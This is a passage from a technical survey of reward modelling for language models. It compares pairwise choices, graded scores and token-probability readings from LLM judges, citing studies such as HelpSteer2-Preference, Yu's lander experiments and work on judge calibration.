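The spacing between scores also affects how quickly a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, reinforcement learning can be extremely slow even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can produce a better policy in the same time. A reward model can also give varied scores to one language model's answers and nearly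 equal scores to another's, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how well it will train a particular policy. Experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

There is direct evidence that changing the spacing between rewards while keeping their order can improve a policy. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts a reference value from each Bradley-Terry reward and takes the log σ of the difference. Differences of −2, 0 and 2 become −2.13, −0.69 and −0.13, so improving a poor answer counts for more than improving a good one. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, policies trained on the transformed rewards did substantially better than those trained on the original ones.

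When a developer adds several rewards together, the final ranking can depend on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. The totals are 3 and 2, which favours the first answer. Applying the log-sigmoid function to each score before adding preserves the order for each quality, but the totals become −2.13 and −0.63, which favours the second answer.

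A developer who trusts only the order of the rewards can discard the gaps between them. *InfAlign* (2024) does this by converting each reward to its position among the starting model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two reward models that rank the answers in the same order then give identical scores. In the three-answer example, the best answer would get about 45% in every row of the table. The conversion keeps meaningless gaps from affecting the policy, but it also discards any real information in them.

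### When the preferred answer always wins

Spacing causes the most trouble when one answer wins every comparison, because no finite reward gap then fits the hard labels best. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that an infinite gap in the formula above gives the losing answer a probability of zero for any value of τ, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy.

This can happen even when people's preferences aren't unanimous. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour A about half the time. Many datasets have just one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous.

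Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models avoid the worst of this because they underfit, and so never reach the extreme reward gaps needed to fit the labels exactly. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. On this account, an imperfect fit to hard verdicts is useful because it keeps the rewards small enough for the penalty to work.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization, uses the probability of being preferred as the reward instead of its logit. With the logit, a rise from 95% to 98% adds about as much reward as a rise from 50% to 72%, while the probability can't exceed 1. Suppose the starting model finds two answers equally likely and A always beats B. If each answer is compared with a random draw from the same pair, and a tie counts as half a win, A has a reward of 0.75 and B has 0.25. The best policy then writes A 62% of the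 time with a penalty weight of 1, and 99% of the time with a weight of 0.1. The developer can again use this weight to control how far the policy moves, even though the labels are unanimous.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Picking the best of several answers treats each prompt separately, but a policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving its answers to some can worsen its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that it rose for 27% of them, even though the average loss fell.

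Knowing which answer is better on each prompt doesn't settle such trade-offs. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one policy corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another improves the answers to two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second policy wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only the winner on each prompt can always find the best policy among those that training can reach. Ranking answers across prompts wouldn't be enough either, because a ranking doesn't show whether one large improvement outweighs several small ones.

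The gap between two Bradley-Terry rewards measures how reliably one answer beats the other. Almost everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both comparisons produce win rates near 100% and therefore similar reward gaps. A perfectly calibrated judge would give both the same high probability, so the policy can't learn which correction matters more, even from accurate confidence. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay for each improvement, which measures the strength of a preference directly.

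## Choices against scores on the same material

A choice shows which of two answers is better, and a pair of scores also shows by how much. Scores should therefore be more informative, provided the judge uses the scale consistently. A fair test needs both kinds of label on the same answers, since otherwise the answers could explain any difference between the resulting reward models.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, collected both scores and choices for the same pairs of answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025). Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked one of six steps, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared both answers invalid. They couldn't call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at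 small differences. Three to five people labelled most pairs.

The labelers often disagreed about the strength or direction of the preference. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers averaged the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement to 0.88, though discarding disagreement automatically raises such a figure.

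The choices and ratings mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the five-point scale was too coarse to separate those answers.

### Regression against Bradley-Terry

The researchers trained all their reward models from Llama 3.1 70B. A regression model learned to predict the helpfulness rating of a single answer by minimising the squared error. The Bradley-Terry models learned from the choices, with three different losses. Write Δ for the preferred answer's reward minus the other's, and m for the strength of the preference, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The losses are

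plain: −log σ(Δ)

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m log σ(Δ).

Meta used the margin loss for Llama 2. The scaled loss counts a pair m times. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for models trained directly from Llama and for models that started from the trained regression model.

| Reward model | Trained directly | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
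| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

RewardBench has 2,985 items, so the standard error of each score is at least half a point. The regression and scaled models are therefore effectively tied, while the model trained on choices without preference strength did slightly worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little if training uses everything the annotators recorded. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used RewardBench itself to choose which version of each model to report.

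The scaled loss may work better than the margin loss because it is smaller for pairs that the model already orders correctly. If annotators called the answer much better and Δ is 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model has the order badly wrong, with Δ at −3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. Strong preferences are also less likely to be annotation mistakes, so it makes sense to give them more weight.

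Combining both kinds of label gave the best result. A second round of training on the real choices brought the score to 93.7, against 92.9 when the researchers used pairs converted from the ratings instead, so the gain didn't come merely from the extra round. DPO on the real choices also produced a better policy than DPO on the converted ratings. It scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval, an automated test of helpfulness, against 32.6 for converted ratings and 38.1 for the starting model. On Arena Hard, real choices again did better than converted ratings, by 52.8 to 47.7, but both policies scored below the starting model's 55.7.

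A rating means something on its own, an advantage that RewardBench doesn't measure. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected.

A model can also learn from choices while scoring each answer separately. Wang and colleagues trained models to read both answers and write which was better, and the most accurate of these reached 90.0, below every model that scored answers separately. They suspect that choosing is harder because it implicitly involves scoring both answers and then comparing the scores.

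The annotators saw both answers when they rated each one, so they could adjust one rating in light of the other. A judge that scores each answer in a separate query can't do this, which limits what the data shows about scoring.

People don't always use the middle of a scale either. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) themselves rated questions about research papers, some written by peer reviewers and some by language models, on effort, use of evidence and grounding in the paper. They began with a scale from 1 to 5, but a quarter of the way through, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, so they switched to yes or no. Whether a question refers to the paper's content may be close to a yes-or-no matter. Helpfulness comes in more degrees, which may be why Nvidia's annotators used the middle scores more.

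### Language models asked in three ways

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested whether language model judges compare more reliably than they score. Yu wrote 2,046 descriptions of flights by a policy learning to land a simulated spacecraft, each covering a flight from some moment to its end. Two Gemini judges scored these same descriptions from 0 to 10, ranked them in groups with ties allowed, and compared them in pairs. For the rankings and comparisons, the judges saw the descriptions in two orders. Yu checked the judgments against the simulator's own reward for the rest of the flight, and had registered the tests and predictions before running the tests.

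| Judge | Scoring each | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The percentages in the middle columns are accuracy on pairs, with half credit for a tie. Comparing was more accurate than scoring by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite (95% interval 5.3 to 11.2) and by 9.9 points for Flash (6.2 to 13.6). Ranking was more accurate than scoring by 7.2 points (5.5 to 9.0) and 10.5 points (8.5 to 12.5), respectively. Flash was more accurate than Flash-Lite when ranking but less accurate when scoring, although Yu had predicted that the stronger judge would narrow the gap. When scoring, Flash gave almost half the descriptions either a 0 or a 9. When it ranked the same descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs were tied.

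Ties account for much of the gap. Without the tied pairs, which received half credit, accuracy is about 63% for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash. If the judges had been as accurate on the tied pairs, scoring would have closed more than half of the gap, although those pairs were probably harder. The test also used only the rating that the judge wrote. Averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did in direct RLAIF, would have broken many of the ties. The result therefore favours written choices over written scores, but not necessarily over every kind of score.

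When the true rewards were nearly equal, all three formats were close to chance. Comparing had its advantage of 10 to 15 points on pairs with clear differences, where a judge loses the most accuracy by giving both descriptions a 9.

The judges' overall accuracy looks poor partly because the simulator they were compared against applies an odd rule that nobody had told them about. When one spacecraft crashed and the other didn't, their rankings were essentially perfect. When one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on the ground with its engines firing slightly, and the simulator gives no landing bonus in that case.

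*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) found a similar pattern in a small public sample of chat answers, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the reference. When the judge's scores for two answers differed, the better answer had the higher score 73.6% of the time. When the scores were equal, the reference preferences split almost evenly. Because the judge's preferences were derived from separate scores, the results show that the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size, but not that asking the judge to choose would have worked better.

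### Close pairs in training

Near-chance accuracy on close pairs need not do much harm. In simulations with perfect labels, Yu's policy reached an average return of 262. Flipping 25% of the labels at random reduced this to 70, but concentrating the same share of flips on near-ties reduced it only to 258. A wrong choice between two nearly equal outcomes makes the policy only slightly worse.

This protection fails when nearly every pair is close. Yu also trained policies on a language model's rankings, with an extra requirement to land on the left half of the pad. The judge had picked the left landing in 98% of trial comparisons, yet in the first experiment every flight crashed. Early in training, the judge almost always compared two crashes, and the flight descriptions left out the speed and leg contact that separate a near-landing from a violent impact. After those details were added, 99%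 of the flights that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% under the simulator's ordinary reward. But only 27% of flights landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons were perfect, and the judge was still right in only 53% of comparisons between nearly tied crashes.

### No common scale, no magnitudes

Scores given to answers separately are comparable only if the judge uses the same standard in every query. Scores can't be compared reliably across subjects if the judge is lenient about poetry and strict about code, or even within a subject if its standard drifts between queries. When the judge compares two answers directly, it applies the same standard to both, so its leniency or strictness largely cancels out.

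A choice between two options doesn't record how much better one is than the other. Yu gives an example with two actions. The first always earns 0, and the second earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 20 otherwise, so its average is −1.1. Training on comparisons favours the second action because it wins 90% of them. In a similar experiment with five actions, training on comparisons led to the wrong action in all 20 runs. GRPO with the actual rewards did too, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Using the rewards without that division led to the right action every time. Collecting scores therefore doesn't protect against rare, large losses if the training method then rescales the scores.

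Choices can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which separate scores can never do. Suppose three answers have a true order and the judge gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of such a cycle is p(1 − p), which is 9% for a judge that is right 90% of the time, 22% at 66%, and 25% for random guessing. Real errors aren't independent. A judge that always picks the longer answer is often wrong but never produces a cycle, so a low rate of cycles isn't evidence of accuracy. Asking for a ranking of the whole group rules out cycles within that query, but the ranking can still be just as wrong.

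Cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same reward. The order-consistency argument doesn't apply here, because there is no single true order for a reward model to recover.

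### "Slightly better" and "tie"

Labels such as "slightly better" fall between a bare choice and a full score. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn them into soft labels, with 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse". They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer, so its soft label is 0.75.

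Their theory assumes that the labels on each pair average out to the share of the population preferring A. If that share is 80% and there are two options, 80% of annotators must say "better", which counts as 1. With "same" added at 0.5, 60% could say "better" and 40% "same", which also averages 0.8. With quarter steps, 20% could say "better" and 80% "slightly better", which counts as 0.75. Because the average is the same in all three schemes, they train the same reward model given unlimited data. But the variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06 and then to 0.01, so finer labels are less noisy. The researchers prove that labels meeting the assumption give a reward model no more room to fit noise than binary labels do, and usually less.

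They tested this on two small models, using labels simulated from a larger reward model's probabilities. Adding a tie to the binary labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 80.2% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Using five levels instead of three raised Llama's accuracy further, to 81.0%, but left Gemma's unchanged.

In a second experiment, making a quarter of the training pairs ties mainly improved the size of the reward gaps. Llama's loss against the larger model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33, while its accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 76.6% to 76.7%. A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so the rewards trained without ties were overconfident enough to do worse than that. Nvidia's researchers discarded their zero-preference pairs, but those pairs came from disagreement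 between annotators, who could not declare a tie.

The simulation satisfied the assumption by design. A language model judge that gives the same label every time doesn't provide varied judgments whose errors could average out, so its "slightly better" would have to accurately reflect how people divide on each pair.

A reward model can also learn graded scores when its training data contain only choices. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the other:

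P(A above B) = Σ P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s), summed over s from 1 to 9.

Suppose A gets 6, 7 and 8 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, while B gets them with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. A scores higher than B with probability 0.47, lower with probability 0.17, and the same with probability 0.36. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.1 for A and 6.7 for B. Using the most likely rating instead of the average lowered this model's performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because of ties. That drop suggests how much using written scores may have lowered performance in Yu's test.

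The new loss itself helped less. Replacing it with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered results on general tests by 1.1% to 2.1%. On pairs from role-play data, the new loss scored 71.3% and Bradley-Terry with a margin scored 71.0%. After general data was added, they scored 74.4% and 75.3%. Labelling each answer good, normal or bad raised the scores to 72.1% without the general data and 75.8% with it. The labels also cut the calibration error of a larger model's quality judgements from 10.6 to 5.2 points. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, judgements of single answers added information that choices lacked.

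### A slight majority against a strong minority

The most serious objection to choices applies even when everybody chooses correctly. In this example, two groups of people value answers A and B on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Minority | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. But B is much better on average, because the minority loses far more under A than the majority gains. A perfectly calibrated judge wouldn't fix this, because it would correctly estimate that 60% of people prefer A.

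Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this kind of loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that the trained policy delivers. Here, a policy that always writes A has a ratio of 0.66/0.40, or 1.65. In their model, people pick A over B with probability σ(β × (value of A − value of B)), so a larger β makes choices less random. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At β = 5 the exact bound is 2.53, so even the best method delivers only about 40% of the achievable value in the worst case.

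The randomness in people's choices partly answers this objection, because people who barely care will choose inconsistently. At β = 5, the majority picks A only 62% of the time and the minority picks it 2% of the time, so A wins just 38% of comparisons and the reward model correctly favours B. At β = 20, the majority picks A 88% of the time, so A wins 53% overall and the reward model wrongly favours A again. How consistently people choose reflects how strong their preferences are, and this information is lost when hard labels record only a judge's most likely verdict.

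The training method is partly at fault. Gölz and colleagues prove that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least roughly β, which can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay near its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback achieves roughly β/2, the best possible, with or without that limit. Instead of assigning each answer a reward, it searches for a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. In the three-way cycle above, that policy would give each answer a third of the time. This doesn't fix the example with two groups, though, because with only two answers and decisive people, the method's only information is that A wins 60% of the time.

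Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for the better answer, which records how strongly they prefer it as well as which one they choose. Their five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which took roughly 6% to 10% longer than plain choices. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices, though part of that advantage comes from testing it on the quantity it was trained to predict. The amounts also included more small differences and fewer very large ones than the Bradley-Terry model implies.

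People may state amounts of money as inconsistently as they use a scale from 1 to 10. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This corrects for people who name large sums for everything, but it erases the difference between someone who cares deeply about every answer and someone who hardly cares. Their theorem also does not cover the dispute between groups, because it concerns a single developer's preferences across prompts.

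The case for collecting magnitudes from a language model judge depends on whether the judge can measure them. Sood argues that discarding them loses little when they were mostly noise, and that win rates are enough for deciding whether one model should replace another. A safety threshold, however, needs an absolute score. A compromise between choices and scores is to record the strength of each choice on a scale with a few steps. If the minority in the example, who prefer B, say "much better" and the majority, who prefer A, say "slightly better", the scaled loss from HelpSteer2-Preference counts 40 × 3 = 120 votes for B against 60 for A, and B gets the higher reward. This works as long as "much better" means about the same thing to both groups.

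## The written verdict against the probability behind it

Yu's Gemini judges gave equal scores to about half the pairs, but Yu recorded only the score each judge wrote. Two equal scores can come from different token probabilities. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) kept the judge and the question the same and changed only how they read the judge's answer.

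One way is to take the mode, the option with the highest probability. The other is to take the mean, the probability-weighted average that Lee and colleagues used as a reward in direct RLAIF. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9 with these probabilities:

| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 7 | 7.4 |
| Answer B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 |

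The mode gives a tie and the mean prefers A.

### Scores: most of the gain comes from ties

The judges were GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Prometheus 2, which is fine-tuned for judging. Each judge scored answers one at a time, scored two answers in one prompt, and chose the better of two, with and without writing a short explanation first. The researchers checked the results against RewardBench and 1,132 pairs on which human annotators were unanimous, taken from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. A tie earned half a point.

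The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows the results for answers scored one at a time without an explanation.

| Judge and test | Accuracy of mode | Accuracy of mean | Pairs tied by mode | Accuracy of mean on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% | 21% | 62% |
| Llama, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |
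| Llama, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% | 45% | 71% |

Ties explain nearly all of the gain. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's mean was right on 72% of the tied pairs, 22 points above the 50% credit given for ties. Since 17% of pairs were tied, that adds 3.7 points, close to the actual gain of 4.0. On the other pairs, the two methods differed in accuracy by at most one point.

A finer scale, from 1 to 99, didn't reduce ties. GPT-4o's modal scores tied on 20% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 17% on the original scale, probably because the model tends to output round numbers. When it explained its scores on MT-Bench, it gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and each neighbouring number only 0.002. Three other methods that use the whole distribution scored between 87.8% and 88.4% on the original scale, so the choice among them matters little.

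Wang and colleagues also turned each result into a prediction from 0 to 1 that A is better, and measured the squared error. The mode can only predict 0, 0.5 or 1. For the mean, they divided the gap between the two means by a measure of the scores' spread, which gives A 0.68 in the example. If A is better, the squared error is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a tie (0.5). Using the mean instead of the mode lowered GPT-4o's error from 0.118 to 0.102 on RewardBench and from 0.145 to 0.097 on MT-Bench.

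### Choices: the gain comes from combining two orders

When a judge chooses between A and B in a single query, the mode and the mean always give the same winner, because the more likely option has a probability above one half. They can differ only when a developer combines several queries, as Lee and colleagues did with the two orders of a pair. Two conflicting written verdicts make a tie, but the averaged probabilities can still favour one answer.

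GPT-4o gained little from this. Without explanations, its accuracy on choices rose from 89.7% to 90.5% on RewardBench and from 85.6% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. Smaller judges, which are more prone to position bias, often gained more. Llama with explanations, for example, rose from 68.9% to 74.2% on RewardBench. But Prometheus without explanations fell from 43.0% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of combining the orders from the effect of the mean by adding a third option, a tie. These are Llama's RewardBench results with explanations:

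| | Decide in each order, then combine | Combine the orders, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 56.7% | 73.1% |
| Mean | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Once the researchers averaged the two orders' probabilities before deciding, the mode was as accurate as the mean. So a developer who wants only a winner benefits from the probabilities when combining the two orders, but not when reading a single verdict. The mean still had the lower squared error (0.222 against 0.265) because the mode gives an outright winner even when the two orders conflict.

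Offering more options didn't make the choices more accurate. On RewardBench, GPT-4o without explanations scored 90.5% with two options, 90.4% with three and 89.5% with five. On MT-Bench, five options lowered its squared error from 0.101 to 0.087 but barely changed its accuracy.

### How an explanation narrows the distribution

Anthropic clamped its labels for Constitutional AI because written reasoning pushed the judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning narrows the judge's distribution, using the average standard deviation after converting every scale to 0–1. The table gives their RewardBench figures.

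| Judge and format | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one answer | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama, scoring one answer | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama, choosing between two | 0.215 | 0.318 |

The two distributions in the opening example each have a standard deviation of 0.10 on this scale, which is typical of GPT-4o when it scores without explaining first. When it does explain first, the typical spread is closer to that of a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8, so the mean adds much less to the mode. For choices, even GPT-4o's immediate answers were close to hard labels. Their spread of 0.065 is the same as that of a judge that gives its choice a probability of 99.6% on every pair.

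Removing the explanation raised accuracy on single-answer scoring by an average of 6.5 points when the mean of the judge's score distribution was used, but by only 1.4 points when the mode was used. Most of the gain with the mean came from the small judges, while GPT-4o gained 0.6 points.

Small judges still needed the explanation when choosing between two answers. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, worse than guessing, and Llama fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench. The researchers suggest that comparing two answers takes a more capable model, so the reasoning helps a small one more than the lost spread hurts it. Asking for a score for each answer in the same prompt largely removed the need for an explanation, perhaps because the scores serve as an intermediate step. Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench this way. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, leaving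 out the explanation raised its accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but lowered it from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also found that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, used as a judge, agreed better with people when it gave its score before its explanation. This cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10. But both studies used short explanations from models that weren't trained to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to do so, was far more accurate than GPT-4o on JudgeBench, so these results don't justify avoiding reasoning models as judges.

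### Averaging over many runs

A single explanation doesn't show how often another might have led to a different verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to check a solution and then answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. To account for this variation, their best version writes 32 separate checks of the same solution and averages the probabilities. If 20 checks end in a near-certain yes and 12 in a near-certain no, the score is about 0.63, which reflects the disagreement between checks.

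Using a 9-billion-parameter verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to school mathematics problems raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. In one example, a conventional reward model scored a wrong solution at 0.999, while the generative verifier scored it at 0.0015. Reasoning probably helped more here than in Wang and colleagues' tests because mathematical mistakes can be found step by step and the verifiers had trained on written-out checks of solutions.

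If the judge writes no explanation, repeated runs only estimate the mean score, which the token probabilities give exactly in one run. In the opening example, the average of ten sampled scores for A would have a standard error of 0.25 points. A single sampled score is less reliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* sampled ten ratings of each answer from 12 judges. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%.

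### The probability of "yes" and the model's activations

The same study compared written scores with three other signals that don't require sampling: the mean score, the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether an answer is good, and the output of a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows average accuracy over ten sets of preference pairs, with ties in the written scores broken at random.

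| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Mean score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The mean helped three judges by 4 to 6 points but made Qwen3 much worse. Prometheus failed with both the mean and the probability of "yes" because it didn't follow those prompts. Its probe worked because it used the model's activations, regardless of which token the model was about to write. Unlike token probabilities, though, probes need training data and access to the model's internals.

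Ranking many answers to the same prompt gave similar results. The researchers collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking with GPT-5 Mini's. For Llama 3.3, the rank correlation was 0.45 using the mean and 0.30 using written scores. For Qwen3, it was −0.15 using the mean, 0.40 using written scores and up to 0.46 using a probe.

### Reading the judges of 2026

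Newer judges still produce many ties. Landesberg found tie rates of 24.8% for GPT-5.2 and 59.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested six small open models, including Qwen3.5 9B, and found that the mean usually agreed better with human ratings than the mode did. Each of the five rating scales they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, worked best for some combination of judge and dataset.

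The probabilities can mislead if the judge would have started its reply with something other than its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked small judges to reply with exactly one character. On JudgeBench, Qwen3 judges would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model and the option labels. Comparing the probabilities of the two option tokens still gives a winner, but on these pairs the winner mostly reflected position. The same position won in both orders 90% of the time, compared with 48% when the judge wrote its full answer. Accuracy usually changed by less than a point, because the judges were close to chance on these pairs either way. A similar problem may explain Qwen3 14B's poor mean scores, though the latent-information study didn't test this.

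Two-digit scores cause another failure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a Qwen2.5 judge that writes 85 as two tokens, so averaging over the first token gives about 8. Every answer would have fallen below the study's minimum coherence score. The researchers caught this beforehand and used the judge's written scores instead.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, guard against unusable probabilities by setting aside any judgement in which the valid scores and the option to report a refusal have a combined probability below 25%. Their judges were the older GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

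According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return probabilities for up to 20 tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google stopped providing token probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Developers using many current commercial judges therefore have to rely on repeated runs or on confidence stated in words.

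Stated confidence may also be the better signal on newer models. The same study compared it with mean scores on summaries, using a prompt that warns the judge about past overconfidence and asks it to argue both sides before deciding. Both signals agreed less with experts on qualities that the experts themselves disputed, but the drop was smaller for mean scores with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and smaller for stated confidence with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In a separate test of factual accuracy, the warning and the two-sided argument reduced GPT-5.4's calibration error to 9.1 points, from 12.7 with a simpler request for confidence.

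### Better ranking is not calibration

The gains in accuracy don't show that a judge's probabilities are calibrated, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher number. In the latent-information study, the probabilities of "yes" were mostly near 0 or 1. Phi-4's probabilities still ranked pairs slightly better than its written scores did, but they had a lower correlation with reference ratings (0.52, compared with 0.59 for written scores).

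A lower squared error doesn't prove better calibration either, because squared error depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A judge that is right 90% of the time and always assigns its verdict a probability of 99% has a squared error of 0.10, while a perfectly calibrated judge that is right 70% of the time and always assigns 70% has an error of 0.21. The errors that Wang and colleagues report for scores also depend on the formula they use to turn two distributions into one prediction, so those errors don't measure the calibration of the judge's own probabilities.

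When a developer combines many comparisons, poor probabilities can produce a worse ranking than the winners alone. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.55, A to C with 0.55, and B to C with 0.99. A wins both of its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the winners alone puts A first. The same model fitted to the probabilities puts B first, because B's probabilities add up to 1.44 and A's to 1.10. If the 0.99 only reflects overconfidence, the winners alone give the better ranking.

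*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting to a judge's probabilities gives the same ranking as fitting only to the winners when those probabilities are consistent with a Bradley-Terry model. Real judges' probabilities often aren't, and for some of the qualities tested, a single judge's winners alone produced the better ranking. The researchers picked each winner after averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the pair, so even these hard labels depended on the probabilities.

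## Pass-or-fail rubrics as training rewards

Much recent reinforcement learning depends on pass-or-fail verdicts, the coarsest answers a judge can give. In the usual design, each prompt has its own rubric, a list of criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this the standard choice. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers use rubrics for tasks without checkable answers, and also alongside checkable answers, because a correct final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was good. OpenAI's safety rules also relied on many narrow questions, but they used fitted weights and the same set of propositions for every prompt.

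### One answer, five criteria

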